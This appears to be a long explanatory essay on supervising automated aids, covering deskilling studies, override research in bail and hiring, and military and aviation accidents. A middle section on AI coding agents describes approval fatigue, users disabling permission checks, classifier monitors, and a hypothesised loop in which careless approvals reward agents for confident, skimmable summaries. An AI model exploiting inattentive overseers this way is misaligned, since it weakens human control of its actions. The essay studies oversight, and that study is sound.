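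Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments to test whether people cope worse with failures as the degree of automation rises. With more automation, people performed better and reported less workload as long as the system worked. When it failed, they performed worse and had a poorer grasp of the situation. The harm was most likely once the system went beyond analysing information to choosing an action. An operator who receives only a diagnosis still has to decide what to do, and so keeps some of the knowledge needed when the system fails.

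Higher automation can still be the better bargain. Let q be the share of cases in which the system fails, G the gain in performance when it works and D the loss when it fails. More automation improves average performance when

(1 − q) × G > q × D.

If more automation raises performance by 5 points when the system works (G) and lowers it by 30 points when the system fails (D), it helps overall as long as the system fails in fewer than one case in seven. If mistakes during a failure are ten times as harmful, the limit drops to about one in 61.

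Most of those experiments took place in laboratories, with simplified tasks and participants who had hours of practice instead of years. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning later tested licensed operators in a realistic simulator of a nuclear control room and did not find the trade-off. Thoroughly trained professional crews may be able to keep track of a highly automated plant, which would fit Bainbridge's view that operators of such plants need more training.

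### Does skill fade?

Airlines have used autopilots for decades, so their pilots provide one test of the prediction about lost skill. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with the automation reduced or switched off. Their skills at handling the controls and scanning the instruments were rusty but largely intact. They had more trouble with the kind of thinking a supervisor needs to do, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed.

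In medicine, the most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy. An adenoma is a growth in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and an endoscopist's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen. They looked only at examinations done without the AI, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Sánchez reports that in 1,443 examinations by 19 experienced endoscopists, the detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

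The study did not assign endoscopists or patients at random, so something else may have changed between the two periods. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, made this objection in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). One possible change is workload, since the endoscopists did 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. Their detection rate with AI was about 25%, also below the earlier rate without it. Lost skill could explain that too, but so could tired endoscopists or patients with fewer adenomas.

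In a letter that shares the study's title, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accept the fall but dispute its meaning. They propose that endoscopists reallocate their skill. When a tool reliably spots growths, a doctor may spend less effort scanning each frame and more on exposing hidden parts of the bowel wall or deciding which growths matter. They consider this harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities that doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. However, a doctor supervising the AI needs the scanning skill to notice what it has missed. Budzyń and two co-authors replied that their work was meant to generate hypotheses. They added that if exposure to AI does weaken unaided performance, trials that compare the same doctors with and without AI may exaggerate its benefit.

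In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) reported a Norwegian trial that found no loss of skill. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. Thirteen endoscopists each worked without AI, then with it, then without it again, over 5,013 examinations in all. The researchers counted the examinations in which the endoscopist found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

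| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced endoscopists found more polyps with the AI, and neither group did significantly worse after they stopped using it. Of the six experienced endoscopists, three found fewer polyps at the end than at the start and three found more. Some inexperienced endoscopists did very few examinations in the last phase, so the trial provides weaker evidence about them.

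Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results may be right. The Polish doctors were switching between examinations with and without AI, while the Norwegians had stopped using it entirely. Doctors who expect a marker to appear may search less actively. The paper cites an eye-tracking study in which endoscopists' eyes travelled a shorter distance when the AI was on. That habit could carry over to an unaided examination later the same day, then disappear once doctors stop using the AI permanently. If so, the fall among the Polish doctors reflects attention more than lost ability, and a hospital could reverse it fairly quickly.

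Two other studies give some support to the Norwegian finding. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), 53 endoscopists did 4,712 examinations over three years, some with AI and some without. In the unaided examinations, those who had started with high detection rates kept improving and the others did not change significantly. Endoscopists might have improved over three years anyway, which could hide a small loss of skill. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that trainees who learned with AI later performed better, but the study followed only six endoscopists.

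Colonoscopy is a mild test of Bainbridge's argument because the endoscopist still steers the instrument and looks at the whole bowel, and the AI only adds marks to the picture. Bainbridge was worried about people who stop doing the task for years, and none of these studies lasted long enough, or removed enough of the work, to settle whether such people lose their skill.

### An aid that failed during the experiment

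Schlicker and colleagues tested whether medical supervisors notice when an aid starts to fail. Their 48 participants listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified each as normal or abnormal, with advice from what they believed was an AI system. The researchers told them that the system had been 96% accurate in validation. They then made its advice worse in stages, so that it was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, they also paired each sound with the visual trace of a different recording, as an extra clue that something was wrong.

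Half the participants saw the advice before they heard the recording. The others followed a judge-first procedure. They recorded their own classification and confidence, then saw the advice and could change their answer.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first ten recordings to 58% in the last ten. At the start, when the aid was working, they did worse than it would have done alone. From the second set onwards, when it was failing, they did better than the aid but worse than the judge-first group's own first answers. The invented clinic had the same two shortfalls in its ordinary and faulty months. The aid was wrong on all of the last ten recordings, so participants let 42% of its errors stand.

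After the experiment, six of the 48 participants (12.5%) mentioned unprompted that the system had become less reliable. When asked directly about changes in the system, 18 (37.5%) said they had noticed a decline.

Judging first did not help. On the last ten recordings, the judge-first group was right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for the group that saw the advice first. The judge-first group's initial answers were about as accurate at the end as at the beginning, which suggests that tiredness was not the cause. But their confidence in those answers fell, and fell sooner than their trust in the aid. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led participants to doubt themselves instead of the system.

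That doubt was reasonable for a single recording. Suppose a participant is right 80% of the time unaided and makes errors unrelated to the aid's. If the aid is 96% accurate, the two will disagree on about 22% of recordings, and the participant will be wrong in six out of seven of those disagreements. But the number of disagreements can reveal a breakdown. If the aid were always wrong, this participant would disagree with it on about eight recordings in ten. A 96% accurate aid would produce eight or more disagreements in only about one in 5,500 sets of ten. A person who treats each case separately never makes this calculation, but a computer can do it easily, which is one reason to have the institution monitor error rates.

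The decline to 60% accuracy would have been much harder to detect. It raises the expected number of disagreements in ten cases from 2.6 to 4.4, a difference that could easily be due to chance in so small a sample.

Over a third of the participants were final-year medical students, and only 11 of the 48 were experienced physicians. The researchers found no effect of experience, but 11 physicians may have been too few to reveal one. The aid also failed abruptly, over 40 recordings, whereas a real system might get worse gradually over months or fail only on certain patients. Such failures would be less obvious on any one day, but people would have longer to find them. Participants also had no patient to examine, and a doctor who could take a pulse or ask about breathlessness might have caught some of the errors. But they had no other patients waiting and no other work to do, and they still missed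 most of the decline.

### Approving an agent's actions one by one

Many office workers and programmers now do this kind of monitoring every day because they use AI agents. A programmer may have to approve each command before a coding agent runs it, and a long job can produce dozens of requests, nearly all harmless.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" when people supervise AI agents. The user has to pursue a goal while judging the safety of every step, and the agent generates plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them. Users get tired of approving and stop paying attention, and the less of the work they do themselves, the worse they become at judging it. They also describe a possible feedback loop, in which a developer treats approvals as a sign of success and trains the next system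 on them, so that careless approvals reward agents for confident summaries that are easy to skim.

Mitchell and colleagues also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to assess, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while the plan is changing. Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these would help, but users need attention to read an explanation, and no display makes up for a session that has gone on too long.

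Research on attention supports the claim about fatigue well. The claim that skills decay is less well supported, since it relies partly on early studies and users' own reports, and the Norwegian trial found no lasting loss in at least one skill. The feedback loop is still an untested hypothesis.

Developers have begun to publish figures on how people use their products. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers Claude Code, the agent that the analysts used in the company's trial. New users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to watching and stepping in when necessary.

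That may be right, but the interruption rate does not measure how many of the agent's errors users caught. Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions), and another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users also have more opportunities to interrupt an agent that runs without approvals.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) has more direct evidence. Users approved 97% of requests to run individual commands but rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed. The approval rate alone proves little, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of commands if only 3% were bad. So the company paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and, once in each session, replaced the text of a harmless request with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused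 it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic compared the testers with a classifier, a program that checks each command automatically. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, and the testers had stopped six of the 116 it let through. Adding the testers' refusals to the classifier's would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

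Anthropic published this experiment to support replacing manual approval with the classifier in its own product. The testers had nothing of their own at risk in the test environment, and they might have read more carefully on a real project. Anthropic also did not report how many harmless commands the classifier blocked in the experiment. Still, the gap is so large that it would probably remain after substantial correction. *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* (Hembree, 2026) reports that Eric Brandwine, a security engineer at Amazon, described the same decline without figures. He said that people who repeatedly approve agents' actions do a good job at first, then an okay one and soon a poor one. Amazon also profits if customers drop the human checkpoint, as Hembree notes.

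The higher rejection rate for plans suggests that people engage more when they face fewer, more important decisions, although they may reject a plan simply because they want something different. Many users have already stopped checking individual commands; by June 2026, 62% had at some point switched off the permission checks or told the software to stop asking about shell commands.

If the classifier blocks the agent three times in a row, or 20 times in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve each action. The user then has to judge the cases that the software could not settle, possibly after hours without a request. In 1983, Bainbridge described operators of automated plants in the same position.

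## Rejecting right advice: overrides in experiments and in the field

A supervisor who stays alert and checks every case can still make results worse by rejecting correct advice, as the radiologists reading knee scans did. Psychologists debated when a person should overrule a formula long before computers gave advice, and the American Paul Meehl framed that debate in 1954.

### Meehl's broken leg

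Meehl's book, *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, compared two ways of combining the facts about a case, a clinician's judgment and a formula derived from past cases. In nearly all of the about 20 comparisons Meehl found, the formula did at least as well as the clinician. By 1996 there were 136 studies, and clinicians had been more accurate in no more than 5% of them, according to a preface from that year quoted in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*.

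Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl argued in 1989 that group statistics are relevant to individual cases. The psychologist Gordon Allport had objected that the rate of reoffending among delinquents in general gives no information about a particular delinquent, because each person is unique. They replied that someone forced to play Russian roulette once would much prefer a revolver with one bullet to one with five, even though that pull of the trigger is a unique event.

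Meehl did allow an exception. If a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but the clinician knows that he has just broken his leg, the clinician should overrule the formula. An encyclopedia article, *Paul E. Meehl*, explains that this fact is special because people can establish it objectively and accurately, and because it is closely tied to staying at home. Meehl thought that mental health professionals rarely have such clear information, so they can rarely justify setting a valid formula aside.

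Probability theory gives a precise threshold for this exception. If the formula gives a 90% chance that the man will go out, the odds are 9 to 1. The clinician should reverse the prediction only on learning a fact that is more than nine times as common among people who stay home as among otherwise similar people who go out. A broken leg easily meets that threshold. A tired voice on the telephone might be twice as common among those who stay home, which would lower the odds to 9 to 2 and still leave an 82% chance that he goes out. If the formula gave a 99% chance, the fact would have to be more than 99 times as common.

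Supervisors do harm when they treat too many cases as broken-leg exceptions. Suppose an aid answers yes-or-no questions, and in 2 of every 100 cases the supervisor knows a fact that proves it wrong. If the supervisor overrides only those two, accuracy rises by two percentage points. If the supervisor also overrides 18 cases that merely seem special, and the aid is right in 90% of them, those 18 overrides correct about two errors and introduce about 16. The net effect of all 20 overrides is that accuracy falls by about 12 percentage points.

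### After an error or a false alarm

People also reject advice because they have seen the aid make a mistake. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to make forecasts, such as how well business students had done, based on their applications. Some participants first saw how far off a statistical model's forecasts were. All participants then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or a person's. Those who had seen the model's errors were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform them. They also lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made the same mistake. Dietvorst and colleagues called this algorithm aversion.

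One error is weak evidence against an aid. An aid that is right 90% of the time has a 65% chance of making at least one mistake in its first ten cases, so a supervisor who gives up at the first mistake will usually abandon it within ten cases. It is more sensible to compare the aid's error rate with how often the supervisor would have been wrong on the same cases, but few people keep track of that.

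De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) note in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* that researchers have found algorithm aversion mostly in forecasting, and automation bias mostly in diagnosis and machine monitoring. Forecasts of a student's grades or a defendant's behaviour are often wrong, whether a person or an algorithm makes them, so users of a forecasting aid often see it fail. They may then hope that a person could have done better, although the errors come mainly from the uncertainty of the future.

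This problem is worse for alarms, because most of the dangers they detect are rare. Suppose a heart monitor detects 99% of dangerous rhythms and also sounds for 5% of harmless readings. If one reading in 1,000 is dangerous, the monitor will sound about 50 false alarms for each true one. After responding to 50 false alarms, a nurse may respond more slowly to the next one or silence it.

Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect. By the rule for acting on an uncertain hazard, the nurse should still go if missing an emergency is more than about 50 times as bad as a wasted trip. But in experiments in the 1990s, James Bliss and colleagues found that most participants answered alarms about as often as the alarms were true. If 30% of alarms are true and a person answers 30% of all alarms at random, that person misses 70% of the emergencies. When nothing distinguishes one alarm from another, it makes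 sense to answer all of them or none.

False alarms do not always lead people to neglect alerts. Christopher Wickens and colleagues (2009) examined alerts of possible mid-air collisions at five American air traffic control centres. Nearly half of the alerts were false, but controllers at centres with more false alerts were no slower or less likely to respond to alerts. Controllers can check an alert against their radar picture, so they don't have to rely on the alert system's track record alone. Designers can also help by making alarms show how likely the danger is.

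### Right advice that specialists did not use

Specialists can reject an aid's advice even when they have had little chance to see it fail. Playford, Brescacin and colleagues (2026), in *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, tested a tool that uses heart-ultrasound measurements to detect a dangerous narrowing of the aortic valve. Five cardiologists read 200 recordings, each once with the tool and once without. An expert panel had judged half the recordings to show severe disease.

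The tool flagged all 100 severe cases. The cardiologists recognised 79.4% of these without the tool and 83.8% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. They still missed about one severe case in six when the tool had correctly flagged it. Most of the errors were in patients whose pressure difference across the valve looks too small for severe disease. In that group, cardiologists recognised 66% of cases without the tool and 72% with it.

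The cardiologists had some grounds for doubt. The tool also flagged 18 of the 50 moderate cases, so about 15% of its flags were wrong by the panel's standard. Playford and colleagues argue that some of those patients may need attention too. The tool's perfect record on severe cases is less impressive because it applies guideline thresholds similar to those the researchers used to define severe disease. When the pressure difference is small, doctors may need further tests to establish how bad the narrowing is. The tool's maker sponsored the trial, which gives it an interest in presenting the disagreements as the cardiologists' mistakes. But the cardiologists read 24% faster with the tool, so they were not simply ignoring it.

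Two papers suggest why people give too little weight to good advice. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own information, although the two overlapped. Radiologists improved on average when the researchers gave them contextual information about the patient. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, ran an online fact-checking experiment and traced the underweighting mainly to people's overconfidence in their own information. If that holds elsewhere, showing supervisors how often they are wrong will reduce underweighting more than persuading them that an aid is accurate.

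An organisation might let people adjust an aid's advice simply to get them to use it. Dietvorst and colleagues later found that people were more willing to use an imperfect model if they could change its forecasts even slightly. Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova tested how letting people make such changes affects accuracy, and describe the experiment in Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop*. They asked 292 students at ETH Zurich, a technical university, to predict other people's mathematics test scores from short profiles. The students could take advice from a statistical model or other people. The researchers had chosen human estimates that almost exactly matched the model's, and told the students that both sources were equally accurate on average.

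When students had to accept the advice unchanged, they chose the model 66% of the time. Letting them adjust the advice raised this by 7 percentage points and made them more confident in their predictions, but their adjustments lowered accuracy. The loss was not statistically significant for the model's advice. Students were also less likely to adjust advice with large errors than advice with small ones, and changed it less when they did, which is more worrying if a supervisor is meant to catch serious failures.

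Higher uptake of the model could not improve results in this experiment because both sources were equally good, but it could where people would otherwise use something worse. If allowing adjustments raises uptake from 66% to 73%, it improves average accuracy as long as the adjustments remove less than about a tenth of the model's advantage. An organisation whose staff would otherwise refuse to use an aid at all could accept a much larger loss.

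People do not distrust advice merely because it comes from a machine. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work graded 5 out of 10. The work deserved either an 8 or a 2, so the grade was always wrong by three points, and a checklist showed which answers were correct. The researchers randomized both the deserved grade and whether the 5 was attributed to a colleague or an AI.

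When the grade was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from a colleague ended up 1.4 points from the fair grade on average. Those who thought it came from an AI ended up 0.3 points further away after statistical adjustment, a 22% larger error. When the grade was too generous, its supposed source made no clear difference. The experiment included no correct grades, so it measured the acceptance of wrong advice and cannot show how often teachers would reject right advice. It does show that attitudes are a poor guide to behaviour. The same teachers leaned, on average, towards being unwilling to let AI grade, yet they corrected its harsh grades less than a colleague's.

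### Judging overrides when outcomes are missing

Researchers who study overrides in real workplaces usually see only some of the outcomes. For example, a court learns whether a defendant would miss a hearing or be arrested again only if the judge releases that person before trial. When a judge detains someone whom an algorithm would have released, researchers therefore cannot tell from the court's records which was right.

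Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail decisions in a large mid-Atlantic city in the United States. Their data cover 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk from details such as age and criminal record, and recommended release or detention. Judges could override it for any reason. They detained 12% of the defendants it recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining.

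Strict judges may see little misconduct simply because they release few people. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they asked what would have happened if the court had instead released the 80% with the lowest risk scores.

Some of the people in that 80% had been in jail, so the researchers had to estimate how they would have behaved if released. The court assigned cases to judges more or less by chance within each shift, so different judges saw similar defendants. Among defendants below a given risk score, some judges released nearly everyone and others released fewer. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the share of released defendants who committed misconduct, and extended the line to a release rate of 100%. That endpoint estimates the misconduct rate if every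 defendant below that score had been released. They repeated this for a range of scores.

Chance assignment allowed the researchers to estimate that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm. Without it, they could only have assumed the best or the worst about everyone in detention, which would have put the share anywhere from 0% to 98%. On average the judges' overrides raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 69% of judges did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random, although this figure has a wide margin of error.

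The overall rates also suggest, surprisingly, that judges did worse than chance. Judges released 83% of defendants, of whom 15.9% committed misconduct. The estimated rate for all defendants, including those detained, is 14.7%. If both figures are right, only about 9% of the detained defendants would have committed misconduct if released. The 14.7% estimate is uncertain enough that the detained may have been as risky as the released, but even then the judges' choices of whom to detain would have been no better than chance.

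The other 10% of judges improved on the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues did, and for defendants whose records looked similar, so the difference seems to come from how they used information that the algorithm did not have. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug use and financial resources, while the others put more on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also set cash bail more often, which makes release depend partly on a defendant's ability to pay. After hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, the weaker judges became much more likely to detain unrelated, low-risk defendants.

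Hiring managers present the same difficulty, because nobody can observe how long a rejected applicant would have stayed. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs similar to data entry or call-centre work. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire whom they liked. The study measured success mainly by how long workers stayed, since half left within about three months, after weeks of paid training.

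Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception whenever a manager hired someone while a better-rated applicant went without a job, then divided the total by the maximum possible with those applicants. On average, managers made 22% of the possible exceptions. A manager whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired workers who stayed 6% to 7% less time, even among managers at the same location with similar applicants. If managers had made exceptions because they noticed something in interviews that the test missed, those who made more exceptions should have hired better workers.

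The researchers could also partly fill in the missing outcomes, because some of the better-rated applicants whom a manager passed over got a job at the same firm in a later month. Passed-over greens stayed about 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap was clearer when managers had hired reds as exceptions. Passed-over greens stayed 14% longer than those reds, and passed-over yellows stayed 12% longer.

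This evidence is weaker than the bail study's because the firms did not assign applicants to managers at random. The data also omit job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green had declined appears to have made an exception. The result held when the researchers looked only at groups with enough greens to fill every job, where such false exceptions are less likely. In the quarter of hires with output data, they also found no sign that managers were accepting shorter service in exchange for more productive workers.

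Even with these overrides, the test lengthened workers' stay by about 26% at a location with an average exception rate and by about 9% at one with a rate one standard deviation higher. But the overrides appear to have lost much of the test's potential benefit, and a firm would not notice this loss by comparing its results before and after it introduced the test.

### When the aid has its facts wrong

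The most encouraging field evidence comes from a software fault. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers on a child abuse and neglect hotline decide which reports to investigate. In August 2016 the county began giving them a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from public records on the family. The system marked the highest-risk cases for mandatory investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to turn one down. The county later discovered that the system had processed some records incorrectly, often leaving out events in a family's history, so some workers had seen scores that were too low or too high.

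De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the scores that workers saw with the scores that the system should have shown. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers chose to investigate almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, but only about 30% of the rest. They also turned down 43% of the cases the system wrongly marked as mandatory, compared with 34% of all cases marked as mandatory. Outcomes supported their choices. Among the investigated cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the county later provided services in more than half of those whose true score was higher, compared with 15% of the others.

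The call workers could spot these errors because they heard the call and could open the same public records from which the system calculated the score. If the system had recorded no earlier reports about a family and the file contained four, the worker had something close to Meehl's broken leg. They had also made these decisions for years without a score, so they knew how to read a file. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people who start the job after the score arrives will do as well.

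The study does not show that workers could improve on a correctly calculated score, because it uses that score as the standard. Most errors in the displayed scores were small. Workers still investigated 57% of the cases wrongly marked as mandatory, and outside the highest scores they were not clearly better at spotting overestimates. But a person does not need to forecast better than the formula to notice that a score is based on a false record. Meehl's 136 studies compared how well clinicians and formulas combine facts, so they provide little evidence about who is better at noticing that a fact is wrong.

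### Aims the score leaves out

An override can look like an error when the supervisor has a goal that the score does not measure. The Allegheny score estimates the chance of later events, such as a child's removal from home or another report. A call worker must also consider what the caller has just said, whether someone investigated the family last month and how many investigators are free. A worker may believe the score and still think something else matters more, so De-Arteaga and colleagues warn against treating every rejection of a score as distrust.

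Bail is a cleaner test because the law in that city lets judges consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court or commit a new offence. Angelova and colleagues still checked whether the weaker judges had other priorities. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm, almost the same share as before. More accurate judges also tended to produce smaller racial disparities among defendants with the same potential for misconduct, so the weaker judges were not trading accuracy for fairness.

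Supervisors sometimes follow or reject advice for reasons that serve them more than the public. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. The judges returned to their usual behaviour soon afterwards, and misconduct hardly changed. Alex Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, compared cases in which bail judges did and did not receive a recommendation. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30% to 40% more common. Albright attributes this to judges having some protection from blame if they follow the recommendation and the defendant reoffends.

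Judges are also more likely to be blamed for a mistaken release than for a mistaken detention. Newspapers may report on a judge who releases someone who then commits a violent crime, but nobody can prove that a person in jail would have behaved well if released. This gap in the records makes overrides hard for researchers to study, and it also makes it safer for a judge to override towards detention.

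### Telling useful overrides from harmful ones

Extra information does not by itself make an override useful. The hiring managers had conducted interviews, and the weaker bail judges had much the same reports as the better ones. The Allegheny workers, however, had information that they could check and that bore directly on whether the score was right. An interviewer's impression that an applicant seems reliable is much weaker evidence, and the test already measures some of what the interviewer is judging.

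How often a supervisor overrides is also a poor guide to their skill. Among the judges, neither the override rate nor years of experience predicted skill. Police work was the only background that clearly mattered, with former officers 25 percentage points less likely to be among the better judges. The hiring managers who made more exceptions, however, did get worse results. An organisation therefore needs to look at what happened after the overrides, but this takes a lot of data. Even with an average of about 610 cases per bail judge, the researchers considered most of their estimates for individual judges too imprecise to rely on.

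Organisations may find it easier to assess the reasons for overrides than the people who make them. They could ask a supervisor who overrides an aid to state the fact behind the decision and say whether the aid already took it into account. "The file shows four earlier reports and the score counted none" would be an acceptable reason, but "This defendant has a long record" would not, because the bail algorithm already includes the record. Even a fact the aid lacks should justify an override only if it makes the aid's advice more likely to be wrong than right. None of these studies tested such a rule, and some supervisors would learn to write acceptable reasons for decisions they had already made.

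Stricter limits could remove good overrides along with bad ones. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that firms might restrict managers who make many exceptions, but warn that this could demoralise staff and would be a mistake for managers who know something useful. Angelova and colleagues similarly conclude that no single policy suits every judge. Allegheny County's approval rule was a milder restriction, and workers still turned down more than two-fifths of the cases that the system had wrongly marked as mandatory.

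## Accidents: the person, the machine or the design

When an airliner crashes, investigators reconstruct second by second what the machine displayed and what its supervisors did, whereas a bail judge's bad override leaves little evidence. Accident reports are the most detailed evidence on Norman's claim that failures blamed on people come from badly designed systems. Testing the claim means asking what would have happened in each accident with nobody supervising, and with the same people using better equipment. Sometimes either change would have prevented the accident. For example, if a pilot pressed the wrong one of two identical switches, either removing the pilot or making the switches different would have helped.

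### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compared the crew's testimony with data tapes from Aegis, the ship's air-defence system. The crew had reported a descending F-14, a fighter that Iran flew, but the tapes showed an airliner that was climbing steadily and sending a civilian identification code.

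The error began with an identification signal. A sailor selected the airliner's track as it left Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. His equipment kept querying the area around the airport after the airliner had moved on, and it probably picked up a signal from a military aircraft on the ground. Another sailor became convinced that the airliner was a fighter and repeatedly announced that it was descending, although his own screen would have shown it climbing. The officer advising the captain on air defence passed this on without checking the altitude on his own console.

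The captain learned of the contact about 3 minutes and 40 seconds before deciding to fire, and spent much of that time fighting Iranian gunboats. The large screens he was watching could not show altitude. The inquiry found no negligence but recommended adding altitude to those screens. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, the defence secretary promised to modify the displays.

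The senior officers who reviewed the inquiry disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. General George Crist thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe doubted that the report was decisive, because the aircraft had taken off from a military airfield, was heading for the ship and had not answered warnings.

A later reconstruction by Captain Kristen Ann Dotterway, cited in the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing*, suggests a different source for the error. Aegis may have given the airliner a new track number and assigned its old one to an American aircraft that was landing. A sailor who asked about the old number would then have received the landing aircraft's altitude instead of the airliner's. This explanation remains in dispute because the 1988 inquiry had ruled out a mix-up of tracks between ships.

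The inquiry also concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data. People therefore seem to have made things worse even though the machine worked. Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian, but Crowe stressed that nobody had ever advertised it as able to identify types of aircraft. Aegis could also have killed the same passengers in automatic mode if the crew had set it to engage any unidentified aircraft that approached the ship and ignored warnings.

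### The Patriot shootdowns, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. In a third incident, an American F-16 pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it.

According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the first crew's display showed an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, coming straight at them. They sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. The Tornado's responder had probably lost power without warning the aircrew. The Patriot battery also lacked the codes for a second kind of query, and its main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States.

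The software's description of an anti-radiation missile was broad enough to fit a Tornado coming in to land. The inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide and that, if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts the time at less than ten seconds. In that time, the crew could have done little except accept or reject what the display showed, whereas a minute might have allowed them to ask a neighbouring battery.

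After the Tornado shootdown, commanders kept the launchers on standby so that someone would take a second look before firing. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how this safeguard failed. Radar interference produced the track of a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare. The batteries below were in automatic mode, so the first launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor searched for a missile, found none, and homed in on the F/A-18.

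The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success because it engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it protected. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days. If the software had misclassified a friendly aircraft as a missile on only one sortie in 10,000, it would have given about four false missile warnings alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third would have been wrong. The board recommended giving operators more control.

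More control can also make a defence too slow. After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often leave too little time to ask. No more ballistic missiles came, so nobody learned what harm the restriction would have done.

### Air France 447, 2009

On 1 June 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France Airbus A330 over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected, leaving two pilots in control while the captain rested. The aircraft also lost the protection that normally prevents a stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the aircraft up. One pilot raised the nose, and the aircraft climbed and stalled. It hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people aboard.

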